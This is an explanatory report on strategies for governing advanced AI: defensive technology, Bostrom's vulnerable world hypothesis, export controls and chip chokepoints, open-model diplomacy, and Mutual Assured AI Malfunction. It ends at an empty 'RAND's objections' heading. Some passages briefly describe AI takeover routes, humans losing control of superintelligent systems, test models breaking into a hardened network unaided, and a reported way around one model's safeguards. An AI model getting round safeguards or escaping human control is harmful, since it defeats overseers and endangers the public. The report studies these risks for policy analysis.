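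Buterin's argument rests on the *offence-defence balance*, which is how easy a technology makes attack compared with defence. Where defence is easy, a small community can refuse to obey a stronger neighbour, so free and decentralised government can survive. Where attack is easy, Buterin expects a war of all against all that ends in rule by the strongest. His examples of good defence are Switzerland and Zomia, a highland region of Southeast Asia whose peoples long lived outside any state. He contrasts them with feudal Europe, where castles were also excellent defences but lords used them to dominate the people nearby. Easy defence therefore protects freedom only if ordinary people control the defences, which is why Buterin insists on both halves of his formula.

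Buterin does not endorse rivalry for its own sake. He criticises people who want to spread AI widely without caring about defence. He argues that their approach may prevent a dictatorship by one particular group, but leaves a constant risk that someone will cause a catastrophe, or will pose as a protector and stay in power permanently. It also offers no good solution if AI systems as a whole come to overpower humans.

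He is equally critical of those who would centralise control for safety, because a central authority is often the source of the risk. His main example is Covid. He suggests that research funded by several major governments may have caused the pandemic, which remains unproven. His stronger evidence is that the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that the virus was airborne. A central authority's mistake can mislead everyone who relies on it. However, many national health agencies were also slow, even though they were free to disagree, so independence did not guarantee a better answer.

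### What supporters would build

Buterin starts with the ways an AI could take over the world, such as hacking computers, releasing a plague, or persuading people to trust it or to distrust one another. He wants defences against each. Against a plague, he imagines a city in 2042 where wastewater monitoring detects a new virus early. Residents carry air testers that receive an update within a day, and any modern medical facility can make the vaccine from open instructions. In his story, filtered air and simple precautions by 60% of people are enough to stop the outbreak. Against persuasion, he favours tools such as Community Notes, which let social network users add corrections to misleading posts.

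The Foresight essay recommends securing computers with systems like seL4, a small program at the core of an operating system. seL4 lets each component reach only the memory and other components it needs, so an intruder who breaks into one part does not control the rest. Engineers have proved this isolation mathematically, and systems that used seL4 withstood attack in a challenge run by DARPA, an American military research agency. The essay also recommends that the US National Security Agency disclose software flaws it has found or bought, so that companies can repair them.

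Supporters want these tools to be open and want developers to give the public earlier and deeper access to models. The essay also presents openness as a remedy for distrust between rivals. If two AI assistants can read each other's code, each can check in advance whether the other will keep a bargain. They might then cooperate where people, who cannot read one another's minds, would not. This addresses the problem the essay raises of rivals who make everyone worse off, but it remains a research idea, and military programmes are unlikely to publish their code.

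Money is another obstacle, because a defence that anyone can copy is hard to sell. Buterin notes that the leading vaccine projects are proprietary, and he proposes new ways to fund open work. Entrepreneur First, a start-up incubator, has launched a programme inspired by his first essay, according to 80,000 Hours.

Buterin accepts that defences may arrive too late. He would make people legally liable for the harm their AI causes, and perhaps also make owners liable if an AI hacks their equipment. If liability were not enough, he would want to be able to cut the world's computing power by 90–99% for one or two years. Industrial AI chips could require weekly signatures from three international bodies, and since the signatures would work for every chip or none, nobody could exempt a favoured army or company. This is a striking proposal from an advocate of dispersal, because any one of the three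 bodies could halt advanced AI everywhere by withholding its signature. The bodies would have much of the power of a global institution, though they could not use it to favour one side. Buterin regards both liability and the chip controls as stopgaps, since he expects a laptop to do within about five years what only a supercomputer can do today.

His long-term answer to superintelligence is a close union of people and machines. The Foresight essay also proposes brain-computer interfaces and digital copies of brains. Without these, unenhanced humans would keep the defensive tools, but the plan for staying in charge of much more capable systems would be missing its last step.

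### The vulnerable world hypothesis

The main objection is that some technologies may be too dangerous for many independent actors to hold. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom argues that we were lucky nuclear bombs turned out to be hard to make. If anyone could have made one from glass, metal and a battery, governments could not have kept the method secret for long or removed the materials from the world.

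According to the hypothesis, continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from breaking the law, no mechanism reliably solves high-stakes problems between states, and people have a wide range of motives. Devastation means the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global economic output lasting over a decade.

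Bostrom distinguishes four types of vulnerability:

- Type 1 ("easy nukes"): individuals or small groups can easily cause mass destruction, and a few of them want to.
- Type 2a ("safe first strike"): powerful actors, usually states, can devastate civilisation and have strong incentives to do so, such as fear that a rival will strike first.
- Type 2b ("worse global warming"): a great many actors each gain from a slightly harmful act, and the harm adds up to devastation.
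- Type 0 ("surprising strangelets"): a technology has a hidden danger, so that even well-coordinated people go ahead with it by mistake.

Bostrom's case for preventive policing comes mainly from Type 1. Some people would destroy a city whatever the consequences for themselves, so the threat of punishment cannot deter them, and the police would have to catch them while they prepare. He imagines everyone wearing a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones. AI would check the recordings and alert officers to anything suspicious. He calculates that such a system would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1% of world output.

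Policing within each country would not stop governments from attacking one another, so a Type 2a vulnerability calls for global governance. Some dangers call for both domestic policing and global governance. If one person with a home laboratory could start a pandemic that killed billions, a single country that refused to monitor its citizens would endanger all the others. Bostrom also doubts that governments could wait until the danger was clear, because it takes years to build surveillance systems and negotiate treaties, and a dangerous discovery might give only days of warning.

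He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, although he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He acknowledges that mass surveillance could help despots survive and that a world government could become a single point of failure, which is also one of the main concerns in the Foresight essay. He does not claim that the benefits outweigh these dangers. The economist Robin Hanson is more sceptical. In *Vulnerable world hypothesis* (2018), he doubts that technology is making the world steadily more vulnerable and warns against relying too heavily on governance.

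Bostrom and Buterin both want protective technologies to arrive before dangerous ones, but they disagree about whether this would be enough. Bostrom thinks adequate protection against some weapons, perhaps including nuclear ones, may never exist. If he is right about even one technology that AI makes easy to obtain, better defences will not make it safe to disperse AI power among many rivals.

### How the number of actors changes the risk

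Bostrom's worry about Type 1 is partly a matter of numbers. If each of *n* actors independently has a chance *p* of causing a catastrophe in a given year, the chance of at least one catastrophe is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

Suppose *p* is 0.1%. The yearly chance of a catastrophe is then about 0.5% with five actors and about 63% with a thousand. Over ten years, the chance is about 5% with five actors, and a catastrophe is almost certain with a thousand. The table adds defences that stop a fixed share of the attempts or accidents that would otherwise end in catastrophe.

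| Actors | No defence | Defence stops 90% | Defence stops 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.001% |
| 5 | 0.5% | 0.05% | 0.005% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 9.5% | 1.0% |

Good defences help enormously, but they would have to stop 99.5% of catastrophes to make a thousand actors as safe as five undefended ones. The figures also show that "many AI powers" can mean two quite different policies. It can mean a handful of rival developers or a thousand groups that can each do great harm, and Bostrom's Type 1 argument is mainly an objection to the latter.

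Even so, a single actor is five times safer than five on these assumptions. Supporters of rivalry have to argue that it lowers each actor's risk. If scrutiny by rivals brought each of the five below 0.02% a year, together they would be safer than a lone project at 0.1%. Competition could also raise the risk by making developers careless. Neither Buterin nor the Foresight essay estimates how large these effects are. The calculation also leaves out the outcome supporters fear most, in which a lone project never has an accident and uses its power to rule everyone else.

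Independence matters as much as the number of actors. Suppose everyone has copied the same flawed model, and the flaw is dangerous only in rare conditions. In one year out of a hundred, each actor has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, and in other years it has none. The average is still 0.1% per actor per year, but the yearly chance that at least one of a thousand actors causes a catastrophe is only about 1%, because the catastrophes fall in the same few years. In a bad year, about a hundred actors would cause one at the same time, and there might be nobody left to help. Correlated behaviour would therefore make years with catastrophes rarer but far worse. It would also weaken the case for rival testers, who are useful because they do not share one another's blind spots.

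### Attack and defence in cyberspace

Cyberspace offers unusually direct evidence on the offence-defence balance, because both sides there already use AI. On 24 November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) explains that attackers were combining agent software, originally meant for testing an organisation's defences, with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. The software works faster and searches more thoroughly than human attackers, and it costs little to run on a large scale.

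Much of the report supports Buterin. The NCSC found that attackers were exploiting no new kinds of weakness, that their activity was easy to detect, and that good security practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. If most attacks rely on forgotten keys and unprotected interfaces, organisations can do a lot to protect themselves without a world authority.

However, good practice protects only the networks that follow it, and an attacker who can search thousands of networks with little effort will find the others. David Chismon, an NCSC technology chief, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because automated defences are not yet mature enough to rely on. NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* (2026) also warns that defenders cannot use AI in the same way as attackers. One likely reason is that a mistake by an automated defence could shut down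 a hospital, whereas an attacker loses almost nothing when an attack fails.

AI also helps with repairs. On 3 November the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, described technology companies fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update. The developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, had patched more than a thousand in a month. At that point experts had not seen a matching rise in exploitation, according to Martin's *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026). But each repair has to reach the people who need it, and The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming ‘patch wave’* reports that the NCSC warned organisations to prepare for a surge of urgent updates.

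A test published a week after the November report makes the outlook less reassuring. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network called Zero Energy, with stronger security than its earlier tests and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that these two OpenAI models broke into it without human help in every completed run, while an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. In April, the best result had been a break-in at a small, weakly defended network. NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) concludes that progress in frontier models "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". Zorz's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the agency urged organisations to revisit their risk assessments.

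The two findings are compatible. In November the NCSC described tools that criminals already had, whereas AISI tested some of the most capable models without the cyber safeguards that the public versions have. If a developer released such a model openly, anyone could try to remove the safeguards, and Buterin himself regards the extra training this takes as only a "speed-bump". The evidence therefore supports having several rival developers more than it supports letting everyone download the strongest models as soon as they exist.

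Defenders could get access first, giving them time to find and fix their own weaknesses. The voluntary American scheme already allows something similar through early release to trusted partners. Supporters of dispersal may find this hard to accept, because it lets a developer and one government decide who counts as a defender.

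## The case for coalitions that control access to AI

A government that decides who counts as a defender can also decide which countries get advanced AI. A *club* is a group of states whose rules or benefits apply only to its members. If its members control a *chokepoint*, a stage of the AI supply chain with so few suppliers that they can cut others off, the club can also set terms for countries outside it. A country that wants chips might have to secure its data centres or promise to keep the chips from a rival. The club doesn't need a treaty to impose these terms, because a country that refuses them doesn't get the chips.

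### Chokepoints in the chip supply chain

Companies in several countries work on an advanced AI chip before anyone trains a model on it.

| Stage | Leading suppliers | Governments with the most leverage |
|---|---|---|
| Refined rare earths and gallium | Chinese refiners | China |
| Chip design and design software | Nvidia, AMD, Synopsys, Cadence | United States |
| Chipmaking machines | ASML, Tokyo Electron, Applied Materials | Netherlands, Japan, United States |
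| Manufacture of advanced processors | TSMC | Taiwan |
| High-speed memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea, United States |
| Cloud computing | Amazon, Microsoft, Google | United States |
| Frontier models | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google | United States |

The narrowest chokepoint is lithography, the printing of circuits onto silicon with light. The Dutch company ASML is the only commercial supplier of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest patterns, and the Dutch government has not let it sell them to China. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), an account of a major AI conference in Shanghai, reports that Chinese contacts thought a usable Chinese-made machine was about five years away.

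China has its own chokepoint at the start of the supply chain, in rare earths. In October 2025 it announced that it would require licences for foreign goods containing even small amounts of its rare earths, but it suspended the measure after a deal with Washington.

Leverage at the early stages works slowly but lasts, because a country without the right machines may stay behind for years. At the later stages it works quickly but is weaker. A model developer can cut off a customer within minutes, but the customer can switch just as quickly if a rival offers something nearly as good.

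### Licences, letters and the cloud

Governments use chokepoints mainly through export controls. A company needs a licence before it sends a listed item to certain places or buyers, and officials can refuse the licence or attach conditions to it. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the licensing system. BIS also claims authority over many foreign-made chips that depend on American technology, so it can forbid a Taiwanese factory from supplying a Chinese company.

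BIS can also act by private letter. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that the law lets BIS "inform" a company that it needs a licence for activity that may involve weapons of mass destruction. BIS has often sent such letters to sellers of chips and chipmaking equipment, usually about particular customers. The June 2026 order to Anthropic, which probably used the same power, was unprecedented because it covered every foreigner in the world.

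Chinese companies could avoid the controls on chips by renting chips in another country. A BIS rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, is meant to stop this. Exporters now need a licence if they know that a data centre in any country will use the chips to supply significant computing power to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo.

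Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of BIS's measure of processing performance. An Nvidia H100, a chip launched in 2022, counts for about 15,800 units, so roughly 760 of them reach the threshold. Data centres that work together as a single system count as one. An operator that has already bought its chips also needs a licence if it later takes on a large Chinese customer.

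The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because BIS sees a high risk that buyers there will pass them on. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they meet reporting requirements. BIS threatens to impose import restrictions or tighter chip controls on countries that tolerate evasion. The rule gives Malaysia a strong reason to police its data centres, even though Malaysia has no vote on it.

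### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration tried to turn these chokepoints into a worldwide system with the AI Diffusion Rule, published on 15 January 2025, five days before it left office. The United States and 18 close allies could buy chips almost freely, while China, Russia and other countries under an arms embargo could buy almost none. Most other countries each faced a default cap equivalent to about 50,000 H100s through 2027, and a government that made security commitments could double its cap.

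Trusted companies could exceed the caps if they met security standards and kept most of their computing power in allied countries. A company with a million chips could place at most 250,000 outside those countries, and at most 70,000 in any single non-allied country. The rule also required licences to export the weights of the most advanced closed models, but not the weights of openly published models.

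The design gave countries in the middle group a reason to bargain, but it also showed many friendly governments that Washington did not fully trust them. Poland was in the middle group while Germany was among the allies, even though both belong to the EU's single market. After protests from industry and American partners, the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. BIS formally rescinded it in November 2026, so nobody knows whether the caps would have worked.

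### The argument for a democratic coalition

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the best-known argument for such a coalition in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He saw no reason to expect AI to favour democracy by itself, since it could improve propaganda and surveillance. He therefore proposed an "entente" of democracies that would secure its supply chain, develop AI quickly, and delay its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. The coalition would use its lead to gain military superiority. It would also share AI's benefits with more and more countries in exchange for their support, until its adversaries were better off accepting the same bargain than competing.

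Amodei still held much of this view in January 2026. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he argued that China was several years behind in mass-producing advanced chips, and that powerful AI would probably arrive within those years, so it made no sense to help China catch up. He also wanted limits on the democracies, including a ban on using AI for mass surveillance of their own citizens. The physicist Max Tegmark had objected in *The Hopium Wars* (2024) that nobody knew how to control the systems the coalition would race to build, so winning the race would not help. Supporters can reply that a lead gives developers time to be careful, but the coalition would have to choose to use the time that way.

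The Trump administration's version is less about democracy. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) sets out the aims of getting American technology widely adopted and keeping sensitive technology from anyone who would use it against the United States. Pax Silica, the American-led supply chain partnership, includes Kazakhstan, which is not a democracy.

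One of the main weaknesses of export controls is that officials lose track of chips after they ship, and Pax Silica could help with this. The State Department is funding a shipment system that would certify where chips and equipment came from. According to Tanner and colleagues, the money comes from a fund created under the CHIPS Act, an American law that subsidises chipmaking, and the system will spread to other Pax Silica members if the pilot in Panama succeeds.

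### The hold on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Amodei's entente depends on allies believing they will share the benefits. The June order to Anthropic cut them off along with everyone else because the company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Digital Watch's *Anthropic AI restrictions reignite debate over AI sovereignty* cites reports that the order applied even to Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, the United States' closest intelligence partners. Britain's AI Security Institute, which had helped test Fable's safeguards before its release, reportedly lost access too.

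The government and Anthropic gave different accounts of what led to the order. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order contained no details, but that officials apparently knew of a way around the model's safeguards. The method was largely to ask Fable to read particular code and fix its flaws, which Anthropic said other public models could also do. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) cites a senior official who blamed the company's response to the government's concerns.

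On 26 June the Commerce Department let Anthropic restore access to Mythos for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, as Fortune (2026) reported. The department lifted the controls four days later, citing the company's commitments to report security risks and work with the government on how it releases future models. According to Cyber Security News (2026), it reserved the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed.

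Politicians who agree on little else, from France's Gabriel Attal and Jordan Bardella to the Netherlands' Geert Wilders, amplified calls for European AI, according to *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (Shamir, 2026). Britain and the EU were also lobbying for exemptions to regain access, according to *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Withdrawal Underscores Importance and Difficulty of ‘sovereign AI’ Strategies* (Chandler, 2026). The Grenada Chronicle reported that the G7 countries discussed a "trusted partner" scheme for access to the most advanced models.

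The EU joined Pax Silica in late June, while its citizens were still cut off from Fable. Its dependence on American technology evidently outweighed its anger, at least for a few weeks. In Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026), an executive at the Canadian AI company Cohere said governments were concluding that they would work with American technology where they could and "build around what we can't".

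Kerry expects the damage to last. He was acting commerce secretary in 2013, when Edward Snowden's leaks about American surveillance led Europeans to look for alternatives to American companies. The Obama administration responded with more transparency and new safeguards, but the distrust remained, and the EU's highest court has since struck down two arrangements for sending data to the United States.

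### Open models as diplomacy

Chinese officials offer developing countries a different bargain, with models they can run themselves and training in how to use them. According to *Token diplomacy* (Capelouto, 2026), in July 2026 President Xi Jinping described a "rare, historic opportunity to encourage open source" and opposed putting one country's security above that of others. If a ministry in Zambia has downloaded an open-weight model, meaning one whose weights the developer has published, no foreign government can switch it off, and the ministry can adapt it to local needs. For many public services, a slightly weaker model on these terms may be preferable to the best model on Washington's terms.

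China's offer of training is fairly small. Xi promised 5,000 places over five years. If 130 developing countries shared them equally, each would get about eight a year.

The models themselves have spread much further. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre et al., 2025) found that Chinese developers accounted for about 17% of downloads of open models in the year to August 2025, slightly more than American developers. Commercial motives may explain much of this. Graylin and colleagues report that Chinese laboratories earn little from text services at home and depend on foreign demand for growth. The laboratories' leaders said the government was not pressing them to stop publishing weights.

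Some of the intended beneficiaries are wary. Chinese firms built Tanzania's national fibre network, but the country is developing an AI system on which start-ups can use either American or Chinese models. Cameroon is testing a small model for civil servants on IBM equipment. One concern is that Chinese models may give answers that favour Beijing on sensitive subjects such as Taiwan. An American State Department spokesperson warned Capelouto about dependence on Chinese infrastructure. In *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership*, Wong and Fedasiuk (2026) warn that cheap Chinese models could entrench Chinese standards, and they want Washington to compete in international forums it has tended to avoid.

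China has also begun to control its own exports. On 16 October 2026 it proposed restrictions on 40 technologies. The Ministry of Commerce's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026) lists 23 in AI, including technologies for large models, agents and computing clusters. Companies must already register before they sell or license any of these technologies abroad. Caixin's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) reports that the restrictions would cover models with more than two trillion parameters unless they have already been released openly, and that future open releases would get licences automatically.

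These exemptions protect China's offer for now. But officials who grant licences automatically could later stop, and a country that relied on Chinese models would then keep its existing copies but lose access to new models.

### What middle powers can do

*AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) defines its subject as the extent to which a nation independently controls its AI technologies. It compares AI with combat aircraft. A country can buy excellent jets and still depend on the seller if it cannot design and build its own. Kerry counts some 46 countries putting public money into about 135 sovereign AI projects. Many of these projects will be safer from an order like June's but not from a chip embargo, because they will still run on American chips.

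Pooling resources would help countries cover the cost. In February 2025 the European Commission announced plans to raise €20 billion for "gigafactories", shared computing centres with about 100,000 advanced chips each. But according to the UN panel's figures, all countries outside the United States and China combined have less computing power in the largest AI supercomputers than China alone.

A few middle powers could bargain for guaranteed access to American models. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan hold stages of the chip supply chain that the United States cannot quickly replace, and they could offer to cooperate on export controls in return. Their position is weaker than it appears in the table, though, because ASML's most advanced machines use light sources made in California and all four places rely on American military support.

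### A precedent from finance

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) has spread a small group's rules to almost every country without using a treaty. The G7 created it in 1989 to fight money laundering. It has about 40 members, but more than 200 countries and territories have committed to its standards, which are not legally binding.

Experts from other countries assess each country's laws and how well they work in practice. A country with poor results usually gets about a year to improve. If it does not, the FATF can put it on a "grey list" with an action plan, and inspectors visit the country before it is removed from the list. The worst cases, such as North Korea and Iran, go on a "black list." Much of the pressure comes from private banks, which may treat customers in listed countries as riskier and ask more questions, charge more or refuse their business.

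Julia Morse (2019), in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing*, found that listing led banks to move resources away from listed countries and significantly increased the number of countries that criminalized terrorist financing. In *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (2021), Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold of the International Monetary Fund used data from 89 emerging and developing economies to estimate that grey-listing reduced capital inflows by 7.6% of GDP on average. However, Balakina, D'Andrea and Masciandaro (2017), in *Bank Secrecy in Offshore Centres and Capital Flows*, found no general effect of blacklisting on bank flows.

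Countries have found it easier to change their laws than to stop crime. The FATF reported in 2022 that 76% of countries had satisfactorily adopted its standards, up from 36% in 2012, but that many were still much less effective in practice.

An AI club could copy parts of this system, with chip sellers and cloud companies playing the role of the banks. It might list countries that let smugglers resell chips or that fail to secure powerful models. However, FATF lists work partly because a country can get off them by changing its laws. China joined the FATF in 2007, but it could not get American chip controls lifted by changing its laws, because their purpose is to keep it behind. A club that wanted the whole world to follow its safety rules would have to separate those rules from the contest with China, or at least offer China terms it could meet.

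### Does exclusion make rivals self-sufficient?

China has invested heavily in chips, but it set up a large national chip fund in 2014, eight years before the main American export controls. The controls probably strengthened this effort, but they didn't start it. This partly answers the common objection that export controls push the excluded country to build its own supply chain, which then removes the chokepoint.

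In Shanghai, Graylin and colleagues found evidence for both sides. Engineers there said that AI chips from Huawei, China's leading supplier, were about two generations behind the best international ones. Huawei compensates by linking up to 8,192 chips into one system, which helps with training but is less efficient for running models. Estimates presented to Congress suggest that China could make a chip equal to Nvidia's H200 in 2028, about four years after Nvidia began shipping it. Supporters of the controls can fairly say that the controls gain time.

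Critics reply that Chinese developers still trained their best models on advanced American chips, which they accessed through partners abroad. That was in July, before BIS restricted such access. If the new rule works, it will remove the easiest way around the controls and give Chinese developers another reason to use domestic chips. Graylin thinks the controls do hurt China, but that tightening them further will achieve less as Chinese companies adapt.

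Several Chinese contacts also argued that laboratories short of computing power cut back on safety testing. The contacts have an obvious interest in saying so, but the argument is plausible. If they are right, the controls slow dangerous development but also make some of it less careful.

Self-sufficiency is a problem at the model stage too. The Conseil de l'IA et du numérique, a French advisory council, thinks Chinese laboratories almost certainly closed much of the gap through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. Withholding the best models makes distillation harder but also sends foreign customers to Chinese open models, so the United States would want to withhold only models whose capabilities are both dangerous and hard to find elsewhere.

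### Who constrains the leader?

The FATF reviews the United States like other members, and it has grey-listed members such as Iceland, Turkey and South Africa. But power seems to help a member stay off the list. Reviewers found in 2016 that the United States failed the standard on identifying the real owners of companies, yet the FATF has never grey-listed it. In 2025 the US Treasury exempted American companies from a reporting duty that Congress had created to address the problem.

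Allies have even less control over American AI policy. Under the November rule, the commerce secretary can, after consulting the secretary of state or the national security adviser, add countries to the five that need chip licences. American courts might limit some uses of export controls. The Harvard Law Review questions whether giving a foreigner access to a model counts as an "export", since BIS has said that potential access alone does not count as releasing technology. But Anthropic complied with the government's order at once, and the government lifted it after 18 days, which left the question unsettled.

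This weakens the entente argument more than the risk of Chinese self-sufficiency does. Amodei's coalition works only if its members trust Washington to keep sharing, and no rule obliges it to. Omran Sharaf, a senior official in the United Arab Emirates, told Axios that trusted partners should be included in decisions about such controls instead of having them imposed. Washington could promise its allies advance notice, published criteria and a chance to object. This would slow it somewhat in an emergency but give its allies less reason to build substitutes.

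## The case for deterrence between rival states

American allies can only ask Washington to show restraint in developing AI, but a rival can threaten cyberattacks or missile strikes if it doesn't. Some strategists hope such threats could be used to govern AI without a treaty or a world body, because each great power might hold back if the other could wreck its most dangerous projects.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) set out the best-known version of this idea in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit. Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran the AI data company Scale AI. Under their proposal, *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction* (MAIM), states would sabotage any rival's bid for AI dominance. The name recalls mutual assured destruction (MAD), the nuclear standoff in which each side could destroy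 the other even after suffering a first strike.

### Why a rival would not wait

The argument starts from superintelligence, AI that is vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. A state that had it alone could develop new weapons faster than anyone else, perhaps including a way to disable a rival's nuclear forces. That would give it a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead large enough to dominate everyone else. The state might also lose control of the system, which would endanger its neighbours as much as itself. The project therefore threatens a rival's survival whether it succeeds or fails, so Hendrycks and colleagues expect the rival to attack the project rather than wait.

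In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (April 2025), Wildeford and Delaney estimated that China was about six months behind the United States and doubted that either country would pull far ahead. Hendrycks and Khoja reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the research needed to build their successors, could turn a lead of months into an overwhelming one. They also doubt that promises would reassure rivals. Russia, for example, would take no comfort from an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful ends.

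Private ownership of the laboratories might not reassure a rival either. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites research on Chinese military writers who, after Google DeepMind's AlphaGo program had beaten the best human Go players, treated the company's work as an extension of American state power.

The claim that superintelligence could defeat nuclear weapons is probably the weakest premise. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney points out that a state can disconnect its nuclear command systems from outside networks, and that even an ingenious attack could leave dozens of warheads ready to launch. But a government that wrongly believed the claim might still be frightened enough to attack.

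### How MAIM would work

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that MAIM partly describes the current situation. Frontier developers need billions of dollars' worth of chips, housed in data centres whose size and heat make them hard to build underground. Most laboratories also have poor security. A great power could therefore already disrupt a rival's project, and no state can count on finishing its own without interference.

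There is less evidence that governments think this way. In the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis asks why nobody had yet observed threats or sabotage beyond export controls. The institute wants to halt the development of superintelligence. In early 2026, Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* found that neither Washington nor Beijing seemed to be thinking this way.

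The threats form an escalation ladder. A state begins by spying on its rival's projects. If it finds one it considers intolerable, it might secretly degrade the project, then turn to open cyberattacks, and then to physical attacks on data centres and their power supply. At the top of the ladder, it would threaten targets unrelated to AI. Each step shows how worried the state is and gives the rival a chance to halt its project before the state escalates further.

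To keep deterrence from leading to war, Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to discuss in advance which projects they would treat as threats. They also want data centres far from cities, and better ways to distinguish a bid for dominance from an ordinary commercial service. Governments would have to leave their own projects open to sabotage, although they usually protect their most valuable assets. Inspections could later replace some spying.

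The threat of sabotage would not deter terrorists who have no data centre to attack, so the strategy also includes nonproliferation. Governments would track advanced chips much as they track the material for nuclear weapons, protect powerful models from theft, and require safeguards in AI services.

The remaining part is competitiveness. A state would make more of its own AI chips, so that a war over Taiwan could not cut off its supply, and would adopt AI in its economy and armed forces. This is in tension with deterrence, because building up an AI industry for safety also alarms rivals. Whether deterrence holds then depends on how much of this buildup rivals will tolerate.

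### When would a state attack?

Suppose a government fears that a rival's project will end in domination or disaster. Let *q* be the chance of this if nobody intervenes, and *L* the loss it would cause. An attack has a chance *s* of stopping the project and a chance *r* of starting a war that costs *W*. It also has a direct cost *c*. On these assumptions, the government does better to attack if

*s* × *q* × *L* > *r* × *W* + *c*

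The left side is the expected loss that the attack prevents, and the right side is the expected loss that it causes. The table uses invented numbers, with *L* = 1,000, *W* = 800 and *c* = 10.

| Option | *q* | *s* | *r* | Loss prevented | Cost of attack | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | 20% | 50% | 5% | 100 | 50 | Attack |
| Cyberattack, weaker evidence of danger | 5% | 50% | 5% | 25 | 50 | Wait |
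| Cyberattack, rival has dispersed its chips | 20% | 20% | 5% | 40 | 50 | Wait |
| Missile strike | 20% | 80% | 20% | 160 | 170 | Wait |

In this example the state would launch a cyberattack but not a missile strike, and with slightly different estimates it would launch neither. Nobody knows the real numbers even roughly, so two governments could assess the same project and reach opposite conclusions. The rival will give up the project only if it expects to lose more by continuing than by stopping.

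### The comparison with nuclear deterrence

Deterrence of this kind has at least five conditions, and nuclear deterrence meets most of them better.

| Condition | Nuclear weapons | AI projects |
|---|---|---|
| States can see what they want to deter | Satellites and radar detect missile launches | Large data centres are visible, but most progress inside them is not |
| Both sides know the red line | A nuclear attack is unmistakable | Automation of AI research grows by degrees |
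| The target is vulnerable | Cities have no reliable defence | Today's data centres are vulnerable, but hidden or dispersed ones would be less so |
| The threat is credible | Enough weapons survive a first strike to retaliate | Sabotage may only delay a project, and the attacker risks a war |
| Retaliation is bounded | It need not be, since fear of total destruction is what deters | It has to be, or no state would dare to sabotage a nuclear power |

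The last condition shows how MAIM differs from MAD, under which a state threatens to respond after an attack and a more terrible response is supposed to make everyone safer. A state relying on MAIM threatens to act first, so it has to believe that the victim's response will be tolerable. Wildeford and Delaney note that in 2018 the United States declared that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. If China took this seriously, it might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear retaliation.

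Mazarr concludes that MAIM inverts the logic of the Cold War, when peace depended on neither side being able to launch a successful first strike. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that the two systems differ but think it unhelpful to judge MAIM by the standards of Cold War deterrence. They compare MAIM with American efforts to disrupt Iran's nuclear programme, which aimed to stop a project in progress. They add that sabotage can deter even if the victim never learns who did it.

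The comparison with Iran shows what MAIM is for, but it is not very reassuring about the consequences, because Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. Anonymous sabotage also communicates a red line poorly, since the victim may blame an accident or the wrong country.

### RAND's objections

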